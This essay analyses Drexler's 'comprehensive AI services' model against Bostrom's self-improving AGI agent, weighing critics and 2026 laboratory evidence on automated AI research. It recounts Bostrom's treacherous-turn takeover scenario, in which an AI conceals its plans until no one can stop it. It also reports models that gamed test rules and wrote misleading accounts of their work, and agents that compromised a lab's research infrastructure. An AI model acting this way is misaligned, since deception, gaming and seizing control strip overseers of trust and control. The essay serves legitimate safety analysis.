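# Drexler's argument that AI services would come before AGI agents

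## AI services, AGI agents and the view Drexler opposed

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence might reach and pass human ability. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the idea that advanced AI will arrive as a single artificial mind. In his model, superhuman AI is a large collection of systems that perform tasks on request, including building more systems. He expected people to have these services before anyone built a general-purpose agent with open-ended aims of its own.

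### The self-improving agent

The core of that picture goes back to 1966, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) developed the idea into a detailed scenario in *Superintelligence*. The book became a Times best-seller, as The New Yorker reported in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and for several years people discussed the danger in its terms.

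Bostrom's story begins with years of ordinary AI. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone kills the wrong people, engineers improve the software, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Then a research group builds a "seed AI", a general system that can improve itself, and tests it in a closed environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, so the group lets it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and begins to remake the world according to its own values. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In one of his examples, the system's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money. When it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it may conceal the plan until nobody can stop it.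 At that point it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete domination of the world.

The story depends on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, are useful for many different final goals: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources.

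Bostrom also proposed a rough formula in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to it (the effort and skill that go into improving it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard further improvement is). The crucial moment is a crossover, after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) raised a problem close to the starting point of Drexler's objection. If most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the outside world, then the outside world is presumably improving about as fast as the system.

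Drexler calls the AI in Bostrom's story an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. It is a single system that has general abilities, can modify itself, and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Drexler also points out that the humans who confront this superintelligence in the story have nothing comparable of their own, only roughly the tools of the present day.

### A report made of memos

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. It began as a series of Google Docs that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in reply to arguments that AI safety researchers were discussing. The institute published the collection, about 210 pages long, in January 2019. A month later OpenAI released GPT-2, a single text-predicting model that could attempt several tasks, including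 translation, without separate training for each.

The report's origin is evident in its forty loosely connected sections, its considerable repetition, and its terminology, which Drexler admits he made only a modest effort to keep consistent. Some of the later disagreement about what he claimed comes from this. His aim is clearer. Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, took it to be a shift away from the paradigm that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had promoted.

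Drexler starts from where AI systems come from and what people use them for, whereas Bostrom asks what a superintelligence would do. Drexler summarized his reasoning in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can take it over piece by piece and help to improve AI technology. This process eventually leads to a set of services that covers everything.

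Drexler thinks the older picture borrows more from biology than its defenders realise. An animal is an individual that learns from its own experience, exists continuously over time and has to act in the world to survive. An engineered system can have any of these properties or none. Even the "rational agent" of decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected score on some scale of outcomes (its utility function), began as an idealised human decision-maker. Bostrom had warned that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler replied that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

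The same slides set the two models side by side. In outline:

| | AGI agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form | One distinct agent | A network of services |
| What it judges actions by | A single utility function for everything | The objective of the task in hand |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power, more generality | Tighter focus on the task |
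| Source of improvement | The agent improves itself | Automated research and development |
| Pace | Abrupt, outside human direction | Managed, but possibly fast |

The last row matters because Drexler thought automated research could produce progress as rapid as Good's intelligence explosion. He did not promise a slow transition, and he thought people were too complacent if they dismissed the prospect of rapid progress because they found self-improving agents implausible.

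### What counts as a service

Drexler defines services broadly, as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined an AI service more narrowly, as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Most later discussion uses Shah's definition. Drexler treats these bounds as typical of services rather than as part of the definition. Shah's definition is more useful because nearly everything Drexler says about why services differ from AGI agents depends on the bounds.

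Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. Translating well takes a lot of knowledge. A translator needs to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and needs some grasp of human motives and cultural references to translate a novel. Drexler points to the neural translation system that Google introduced in 2016, which engineers trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. They then trained the same design to handle twelve language pairs at once. This multilingual version used no more parameters than the single-pair version (278 million) and came reasonably close to the best single-pair quality. Its internal representations were similar for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, and formed separate clusters for sentences with different meanings. This suggests that the network encoded meaning in a form largely independent of any one language.

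The translation task stayed narrow. The system takes in text and outputs text, and it has nothing left to do once the sentence is finished. More knowledge would improve the translation without expanding the task. The training data, the objective and the limits on computation kept the system within that task, so no one had to define translation formally.

Translation is an example favourable to Drexler's argument, though, because a translator only hands back a text, while much of the work people want from AI involves acting in the world in other ways. Drexler expected the pattern to extend to a wide range of tasks, up to the engineering of urban transport systems, but he left open how wide the range was. He also warned that the same broad understanding could be enormously dangerous if it served an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without limit.

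A service is defined by what it does for a client, so a single model might provide many services, or many models might provide one. In the translation example, one network handles twelve pairs of languages. This conflicts with a common impression of what Drexler meant. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett recalls coming away with the idea that people would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, though he allows that Drexler may not have intended this.

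Services can also be agents. A self-driving car is an agent in the ordinary sense because it perceives, plans and acts, but its goal is limited to taking a passenger to an address. Drexler expected comprehensive services to include the building of "stable, task-oriented AI agents". He thought that developing human-like skills might require training systems with something like curiosity in human-like environments, but he denied that human-like life goals would come with those skills. The car and the AGI agent differ in the scope of their goals, in whether they rewrite themselves, and in whether one system has to contain every ability. These are matters of degree, and Drexler conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Whether bounded tasks keep a capable system safe is a separate dispute.

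### Learning and competence

Drexler's report also relies on a distinction between two meanings of "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for already knowing how to do difficult things. In humans the two go together so reliably that nobody needs to separate them. But if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call that intelligence.

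AI developers routinely separate learning from performing a task. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a training algorithm adjusts a system according to a reward signal, but the trained system can then run without any reward and without changing. Developers can collect the experience of a whole fleet of cars, train an improved driving system centrally, test it, and send the update to the cars, which do not learn as they drive.

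Drexler showed that competence does not require continued learning, so a system can be extremely good at its task while staying fixed. If competence did require it, a superhumanly competent system would have to keep changing, and its developers could never be sure that the system they had tested was the one now running. Shah doubted that this met the actual worry. Safety researchers are concerned about systems that learn or plan while in use, and a trained system with access to external memory could keep planning even after its training had stopped. The objection is fair, because Drexler's point is about what developers can do and gives no assurance that they will keep systems fixed when one that learns in use is more useful.

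### How a collection of services can be general

An obvious objection to Drexler's argument is that people will eventually want something done that no existing service can do, whereas an AGI agent could work out how to do it.

Drexler replies that working out how to do something new is also a task. One service interprets a person's request, asks about anything unclear, and suggests ways to meet it. Other services build a system, test it, monitor it in use, and upgrade it when users complain. Each step is a bounded task, and together the steps provide a new ability. No system has to modify itself, because the builder is separate from the system it builds. Other services develop better builders, in a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

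Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering some region. If a tile covers the requested task, that service answers at once. Otherwise, the request passes to a second layer of tiles, the services that can train a new system for that general kind of task. These tiles are larger but slower, since the first customer has to wait for the data and the training. A still deeper layer does open-ended AI research. The layers provide coverage together, so no single tile has to be very big.

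This is what "comprehensive" means in comprehensive AI services, and it is why Drexler could tell the Puerto Rico workshop that the "C" in CAIS plays the role of the "G" in AGI. In the report, he argues that anyone who says an AGI agent could provide services that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unfeasible or incoherent. That is true by definition, but separate arguments are needed to show that a service-building service this broad can exist and that its products would work as well as a single system trained on everything.

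The loop in which AI research improves its own tools is also why Drexler insists on the phrase "recursive improvement". The term covers any AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, and self-improvement, where one system rewrites itself, is only one form of it. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described the alternative as a base of technology "being advanced at AI speed", with developers quickly adopting each advance and using it in the next round of work, so that no particular system has to be the one that improves.

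### Forecast and recommendation

In a section of his report, Drexler says that CAIS is both a prediction and advice, and his slides describe it as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argues that AI development already produces task-focused systems and is automating itself step by step, and that both trends can continue to superhuman levels without a sudden break. He recommends staying on this path deliberately, by writing guidelines that favour the services model and setting systems to propose, criticise and test one another's work. He thought it fortunate that the prediction and the advice coincide, because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that works with the field's momentum than one that tries to stop it.

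One of Drexler's headings states that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents, which combines two different claims. "Will" is a forecast, and it would be wrong if a laboratory built an AGI agent first. "Readily could" is a claim about which options are open, and it would still hold in that case, since the laboratory would merely have chosen badly. A defender can therefore answer criticism of one claim by falling back on the other.

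Drexler expected that AGI "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented", though he is also often read as predicting that AGI agents will never exist. Shah, in an otherwise careful summary, writes that CAIS "suggests that we will not have AGI agents", and section titles such as "AGI agents offer no compelling value" encourage this reading. In that section, Drexler argued that the practical incentives to build such agents are weak, because services could supply whatever the agents were supposed to be good for. He thought people would still pursue AGI out of scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition, that someone might well release a system to make as much money as possible, and that advanced services would make the engineering easier. He expected AGI to branch off from automated research, in a world that already had superhuman services to help deal with it.

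## Why services would come first

Drexler's case for this order is mainly in Section 11 of his report, and it begins by granting his opponents their technology. Suppose that people will one day be able to build a self-improving AGI agent. Drexler asks what else they could do with the same technology, and what they would already have done with earlier versions of it. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

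1. A system that can improve itself can build AI systems. This is true by definition, since the thing it improves is an AI system.
2. In the takeover scenarios, this skill comes before the wider ones. The system gets good at designing algorithms first, and only later becomes superhuman at modelling the world, setting world-changing goals and carrying out a plan to seize control.
3. Highly capable systems follow weaker ones, with poorer designs, less data or less training. Developers will therefore already know how to train such systems and use them.
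4. Developers will naturally apply systems that can build AI to particular jobs in the research they are already doing.
5. Nothing requires anyone to seal this process inside an agent. The builder and the thing it builds can be separate.

Premise 2 comes from the scenario Drexler is attacking. Bostrom's seed AI becomes dangerous by improving itself, so it must be good at AI research before it is good at taking over. Anyone who accepts this scenario also accepts that, for some period, an excellent automated AI researcher exists and is not yet a threat. Premise 4 is a guess about what developers will do. Drexler says cautiously that packaging an opaque, self-improving system "might or might not" be one of the jobs they choose.

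### Improvement without a self

In Section 10 of the report, Drexler supports premise 5 by describing how people develop AI now. Developers combine generic components and training methods with their earlier work, train the result on data for the task, measure how well it does, and revise it. AI can take over any one of these steps while the others stay as they are. Because the AI systems doing this work improve too, progress per hour of human effort can rise with no obvious limit, without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler compares this to today's research community, which constantly improves its own tools through loosely connected projects. He expected people's work to shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results.

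A development process that people can inspect and direct might be slower than a sealed one, so the sealed one could finish first. Drexler thought human involvement would slow development only slightly. Basic research produces things like better training methods, which have no effect on the world until somebody uses them, so people rarely need to intervene. They do need to intervene when developing applications, but finding out what the customer wants is already part of that work.

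Sections 12 and 13 of the report address the common belief that AGI agents are unavoidable, either because self-improving AI will turn into one or because an agent would be so valuable that somebody is bound to build it. Drexler answers the first reason with the account of research above, and the second by arguing that services could do the same work. He adds that "self-improvement" is shorthand for a fully automated research department, and that enclosing the department in a single system would hide how it works without making it easier to build. Developers of an AGI agent would need every ability that the services need, and would also have to combine them all in one autonomous system.

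Shah accepted that services would arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. He doubted that services would stay ahead, since he expected a single integrated system to perform better once somebody could make one.

### Could, more easily, first

In Section 11, Drexler draws three conclusions that need different support, but he doesn't distinguish them. He opens the section by saying that developers could "more easily" apply the technology to services. In the closing summary, he says they could apply it to services "instead". In one of the subheadings, he says that self-improvement mechanisms would speed up ordinary research "first".

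| Conclusion | Premises needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The same technology could provide services | 1 and 5 | AI that can build AI can build a service for any task |
| It could do so more easily | 1, 3 and 5 | An agent takes extra work, as Sections 12 and 13 of the report argue |
| It would do so first | All five | Nobody takes a shortcut to an agent |

It is hard to deny that a machine that builds AI systems could provide services, since anyone who has one can ask it for a translator. Drexler also claims that services would be easier to build than an AGI agent. His main reason is that services extend existing methods, while many people think an AGI agent needs a conceptual breakthrough. His claim that services would come first is a forecast of human behavior. It does not follow from services being easier to build, because people sometimes do the harder thing first when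 they want it more.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, commented under Shah's summary that in most of the relevant sections Drexler argues only that AGI would not come before services, not that it would come after them. Dai asked why someone could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the Internet. If that is easy, the agent would arrive at almost the same time as the services.

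Shah replied that Drexler would not call Dai's assembly an AGI agent. Drexler uses the term for a system that developers have optimised as a whole for one long-term goal, whereas the assembly's goal depends on what somebody asks the planner to do. Shah admitted that this difference does not clearly solve any major problem. He also suggested that AGI agents could still come later than services, because current training methods produce systems that optimise over a limited period, and nobody quite knows how to get long-term planning out of them. Dai asked why that breakthrough would come later than the ones that services need. Shah agreed that this was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

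Dai is right about the text. The five premises support the view that services would arrive no later than an agent, but Section 11 gives no way to estimate the length of any gap between them.

### A laboratory at 30, 60 and 90 percent

A hypothetical laboratory illustrates a better argument for a gap than Drexler's complaint about complexity. Its research programme consists of 100 tasks that each take one person one week, and a task takes no human time once AI can do it.

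At 30% automation, AI writes routine code, monitors training runs for faults and cleans data. People do the other 70% of the tasks, so each researcher does about 1.4 times as much research. None of the laboratory's AI systems could improve itself, because the research would stop if the people left. But the laboratory already has useful services, including a coding tool it could sell immediately.

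At 60% automation, AI also prepares datasets, runs experiments and trains a model from a description of its purpose. Output per researcher is 2.5 times the original. The laboratory can now build new services on request, with its staff doing the steps that AI gets wrong. An agent built from the same systems and told to improve itself without human help would get stuck on 40 of the 100 tasks.

At 90% automation, people choose what to study and check the results, and output per researcher is ten times the original. A sealed agent would still get stuck, though on fewer tasks. Trying to build one now looks practical, but the laboratory has already been using the same abilities as services for two stages.

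People can use partly automated research as soon as it exists, because they can do the parts that aren't automated. An agent that has to improve itself without help needs nearly all of that research to be automated. This is a reason to expect services first, even if an agent would be no more complicated to build.

The arithmetic relies on favourable assumptions, however. The last ten tasks are probably last because they are hard. If each takes four weeks, the programme's work falls from 130 weeks to 40, a gain of 3.25 times rather than ten. The example also ignores the computing time that experiments take, and it covers only agents that have to improve themselves. Someone at the 60% laboratory could build an agent that never improves, give it an open-ended goal, and cause a good deal of harm.

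### If one algorithm does everything

The laboratory went through its stages in order because AI took over the tasks a few at a time. If a researcher instead discovered one learning algorithm that could master almost anything, the laboratory might go from 30% to 100% automation in a month. Premise 3 would then fail, because nobody would have had weaker versions to practise with. Premise 2 would probably fail too, because an algorithm that learned AI research so easily might learn strategy and persuasion in the same month.

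Shah conceded this exception. He wrote that if people find "the one true learning algorithm", services are no longer on the path to AGI agents. He would then expect someone to build an agent, because services would not yet have captured the economic benefits. He thought the services model was more likely than any single alternative, because it extends existing trends and the others need something qualitatively new, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined.

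Drexler partly answers this in Section 13, where he argues that if the AGI model may assume an unexplained breakthrough, the services model may assume the same one. John Maxwell, another commenter on Shah's summary, similarly suggested that developers could put the one true learning algorithm inside each service without making the result any more of an agent. Both replies defend the claim that the technology could provide services, but not the forecast that services would come first, because the algorithm's discoverer would decide how to use it first.

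AI development since 2019 partly fits this exception. One general training method now works for a great many tasks, which Drexler did not expect. But the first systems trained this way were weak, and developers had years to learn what each version was good for, so premise 3 has held up so far.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a division of labour close to the one Drexler described. It announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the company's AI agents had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they did 3.1 workdays for every human one. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale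 up or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents produced.

OpenAI followed up in November with estimates of how often agents finish a task with no human help, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
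| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages do not show where OpenAI falls on the scale of the imaginary laboratory, because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the company warned that researchers may have changed what they hand over. The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

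There is more doubt about how good AI systems are at AI research than about whether they are improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Inventing a new method is much harder for AI than carrying out a task that somebody has already defined. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to match a recent human method for training a model on its own past mistakes, which they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no Internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training.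 Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of their work. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

Agents do far better when success is easy to measure. Anthropic gave them the bounded task of training faults such as deception and flattery out of a model without reducing its abilities. The agents' best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. In another test, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. It also gamed the rules, and *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how much regrading people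 had to do to isolate the real gain.

All this fits Drexler's description of research as a set of tasks that AI takes over piece by piece, starting with the well-defined ones. It is weaker evidence that AI will eventually take over all of them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the website AI as Normal Technology, says that agents lack creativity and judgment, and warns that limited computing power or the need for real-world experiments could hold progress back even after agents acquire both.

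### General agents in place of specialised tools

In Section 10 of Drexler's report, "diverse, specialized AI tools" do the work of AI research and development. At OpenAI, general coding agents do this work, writing code, monitoring training runs and answering technical questions that researchers used to take to colleagues.

This does not affect Drexler's first conclusion, since one model can provide many services, or his account of AI improvement without a self-improving agent, since the agents help people build the next model rather than rewrite themselves. It does weaken his claim that services are easier to build. Drexler thought that fitting every ability into one system would add a lot of work to building an agent. Developers now start with a system that has most of the abilities, and turn it into a service by giving it a task and limiting what it can access. Dai's planner and executor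 are part of the same product, and removing the limits takes much less work than the conceptual breakthrough Drexler had in mind.

General agents also make basic research riskier than Drexler supposed, because an agent that looks for training methods is running programs on the laboratory's computers the whole time, whereas a training method does nothing until somebody uses it. On July 20, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it added stricter rules for its Astra model in August, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of that lost computing power went to other models. The controls held back one line of research but had little effect on the company's total computing use, which partly supports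 Drexler's view that oversight need not slow the field down.

### Which skills come first

The August rules are also the best available test of premise 2. OpenAI introduced them because of preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. At the time, agents had needed a person to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed successfully, and OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the preliminary evidence was right, a model became dangerously good at attacking software well before AI could do AI research by itself.

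Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that models get good at what they can practise, and that they can practise programming because the code itself is in the training data. For most other work, the data contains only descriptions and advice. In Reed's example, reading strategy guides for the card game Dominion teaches a model to write convincing advice but not to win. Finding flaws in programs is also work on code, so practice at building AI systems is likely to help models break into computers.

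Premise 2 is therefore wrong about at least one risky skill, breaking into computers. Drexler's wording partly allows for this, because he was writing about the whole set of abilities needed to seize control, of which this is only one. Reed's argument supports Drexler on the others. An automated laboratory with no access to real negotiations or elections cannot give its models practice at them, and cannot easily tell whether its next model is better at them.

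But Reed's argument also applies to services. If automated research cannot produce a superhuman negotiator without data from real negotiations, then Drexler's service-building service cannot produce one on request. Companies would have to release a mediocre negotiator, use the results to improve it, and then do the same in other fields. Services would still come before an agent with all of these skills, but they would become comprehensive only as fast as people put them to use, however quickly AI research moved.

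## Whether one general system would displace many services

Coming first gives AI services little advantage if a single general system soon does their work better. Shah expected this to happen. He thought developers would replace systems made of separate parts with integrated ones once they had enough computing power, data and model capacity.

### The record of end-to-end training

Shah's evidence was the success of end-to-end training, or training one system on a whole task. Engineers who wanted a computer to recognise a cat used to write one program to find edges and another to turn edges into useful features, and trained only the last stage, which named the animal. A network trained on the whole task, from pixels to name, did better, partly because training could adjust every stage to suit the final answer. Shah said the same had happened in language processing and seemed to be happening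 in robotics.

An integrated system need not be an AGI agent. Shah thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans. He disagreed with Drexler about whether AI would stay modular and transparent. A commenter on his summary, jvmncs, proposed a halfway design in which one language model supports a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, and all three send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the shared model would become harder and harder to interpret. The design resembles today's foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

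### Tasks that do not come apart

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, made a more detailed case for integration. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) uses its own composition as an example. While writing, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and changed as the essay progressed. He could not see how separate services would do the understanding and the writing. If the writing service received only a summary, it would lack whatever the summary left out, and the gap might become apparent only when it reached a paragraph that needed the missing information.

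Ngo accepted that a capable system might have parts, but he doubted that people should choose them. He argued that nobody understands how the best cognitive structures work, so a system whose parts have roles that people can specify, or even comprehend, would perform worse than one whose parts emerge from training. Drexler can't just call those learned parts services, because each service in his model must perform a known task. Otherwise, Ngo pointed out, every lobe of the human brain would be a service.

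Even if tasks divide neatly, people use most of the same faculties for most of them. Ngo argued that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system. A system that also learned new tasks as quickly as a person does would be better still, because the first customer would not have to wait for data and training, as they would with Drexler's service-building service.

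Something also has to combine the services, and Ngo thought that doing this well for a new task would require a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would propose dividing that job among services too. Shah, replying under the post, said he would make the same argument, and agreed with Ngo that the key question was how far tasks can be broken down.

In the same exchange, Ngo offered a rival forecast in which AI services spread through every industry but never become comprehensive, because they still can't do the hardest intellectual work, such as fundamental research. Meanwhile, research on general agents continues and eventually overtakes the services. Shah thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's.

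Ngo's forecast was about half right. General systems overtook specialised ones long before services covered everything, and OpenAI's research agents are an example. But he expected general systems to come from agents that learned by acting in simulated worlds, and Shah gave reasons not to expect general intelligence from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct answers. The general systems that succeeded were instead built from models trained to predict text, which developers sold as services from the start.

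### Tools that become agents

Before Drexler's report, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a separate argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He thought competition would defeat the proposal to build only "tool" AIs, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so whoever drops that step gains an advantage.

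He also argues that agents can be better even at answering questions, because finding a good answer involves choosing which data to collect, which calculations to run, and when to stop. A research assistant that decides what to look up next will usually do better than one that has to answer from a fixed set of documents. Developers who want a better tool therefore have a reason to train it to act.

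Gwern's argument is strong against tools that never act, but Drexler's services can be agents. The research assistant chooses its own searches and still stops when it has answered the question. Gwern's reasoning makes it likely that services will act with less and less supervision, but gives much less reason to think that they will merge into one system or develop goals that outlast their tasks.

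### Specialisation and lumpy tasks

Drexler replied to Shah by email that the supposed efficiency of AGI agents was "an illusion of simplicity". He argued that large jobs have different parts whether or not anyone can see them, so a single system that did everything would have to recreate those divisions internally, and hiding them would only make them harder to inspect. He did not object to end-to-end training within a service, but he thought competition to do a task well would favour systems built for that task. In his summary, Shah compares such systems to a racing car and a bus, which engineers design for different purposes instead of building one "generally capable vehicle".

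Drexler's reply doesn't really answer Ngo, who had already granted that a single general system would have parts. A system whose parts nobody chose may be hard to inspect and still do better work than separate services. The reply does show that integration has drawbacks, so the dispute is about how large they are.

The economist Robin Hanson treated this as a familiar question about the size of firms. He had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough for one small project to leap ahead of the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he wrote that Drexler makes a similar argument about tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would waste a lot of effort. The critics expect tasks to be very lumpy, and Hanson compared them to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies.

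Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists study the limits on firm size under the label "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, buying is usually cheaper. Hanson thought AI safety researchers were ignoring this history, along with the history of programmers who underestimated how hard it is to build large software systems without internal structure. He accepted that machine learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but expected systems of much wider scope to need much more structure.

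Under the make-versus-buy rule, a single system should handle Ngo's essay example, since the writing needs close coordination with the understanding and it would be hard to specify in advance what one should supply to the other. Translating a manual could go to a separate service. But the comparison with firms fails on cost, because a firm that takes on more work usually has to hire and manage more people, whereas a trained model can start a second kind of work at very little extra cost.

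### Paying for general ability once

Barnett's 2023 update used this difference in cost to object to the 2019 report, which had not considered foundation models. Suppose each task in the economy costs $1 trillion to automate separately. Companies would automate the most profitable task first and work slowly down the list. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to any task costs another $1 billion.

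| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The two approaches cost the same for one task, but the general model costs almost 90% less in total for ten. The timing also changes, because the company can automate almost nothing until it has spent the $999 billion, and almost anything soon afterwards. Barnett called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

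The calculation assumes that nearly all of the cost is shared and that an unfinished general model is useless. The second assumption is too strong, since companies sold each generation of language models while training the next. Barnett recognised this, and said that generality comes in degrees and had grown with each GPT model. He still expected a fast transition. He guessed that a model that can automate nearly everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing to train as one that can automate a few valuable tasks.

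He also argued that specialised systems would survive because large models are expensive to run. After adapting one to a task, a company will want to shrink it as far as the task allows. A translator can be small, but an AI chief executive probably can't be, because the job benefits from knowing about everything. On this view there are still many services, but most of them are adapted from a few expensive models that only a few companies can afford to build.

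This concentration may not contradict the original report. One commenter remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services being housed on one floor of Google DeepMind's building.

### One AI or millions of copies

Barnett credited Drexler with correctly predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter objected that this was true only in a trivial sense, and that "in the sense that matters, we have only a handful of AIs." The commenter argued that every copy of GPT-4 has the same memories and largely the same values, that the copies have no rival factions, and that an upgrade reaches all of them together. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had also expected an AGI to copy itself, so the existence of copies did not count against him.

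Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not plot with its other instances, and that a different prompt could change how it behaved. He also compared general models to office workers, who can each do many kinds of work but still divide it among themselves.

Barnett and the commenter were counting different things. Counting models, of which there are few, shows how many different sets of values or hidden flaws there are, while counting running copies shows how many separate jobs are under way, each with its own instructions and access. The millions of staff in Barnett's office are almost all the same person, which is quite far from the varied collection of systems Drexler described in 2019. The commenter's single entity would require the copies to pursue something together, which they did not do in 2023.

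### Drexler's revision

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023. He wrote that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He conceded most on his claim that an agent would be more complex than services, saying that language models undercut it "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how one system could have very broad abilities. He also admitted that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought.

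Drexler then argued that the same evidence supported his view. A model that already understands language and the world needs only a prompt, or a little extra training, to become a legal clerk or a code reviewer. Generality therefore makes specialisation easier, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable. This reply works against the claim that general models put an end to services, but it gives up the 2019 account of how services get their abilities, because the clerk and the reviewer now get nearly all of theirs from the same general model.

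By June 2025, Drexler was arguing again for specialised models. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) starts from the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to a model's size (its number of parameters) multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase the data in proportion to the size, so the cost rises with the square of the size. A model one tenth as large costs a hundredth as much to train, and one budget can pay for any of these:

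| Models trained | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Relative cost of running one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 1/10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1/100 |

Barnett's calculation assumes that tasks share 99.9% of their cost, whereas Drexler's totals give the full benefit only if the small models don't all learn the same things. Suppose each of the 10,000 models spends four fifths of its capacity on language and common sense. Together, they still have 10 trillion parameters for their own fields, twenty times the size of the big model. But each has to reason with the general ability of a 4-billion-parameter model, which is a serious handicap if Ngo is right that most tasks rely on the same faculties. Drexler's remedy is to keep some large models as coordinators, so that generality "becomes a specialized role".

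Drexler acknowledged that specialisation had produced limited results so far. Experts in a field rarely know how to train models, companies that can train them lack the field expertise, and training one model on everything had proved "unexpectedly powerful". Shah had predicted that last result in 2019. Drexler expected the obstacles to fall as AI took over training and coordinating specialist models.

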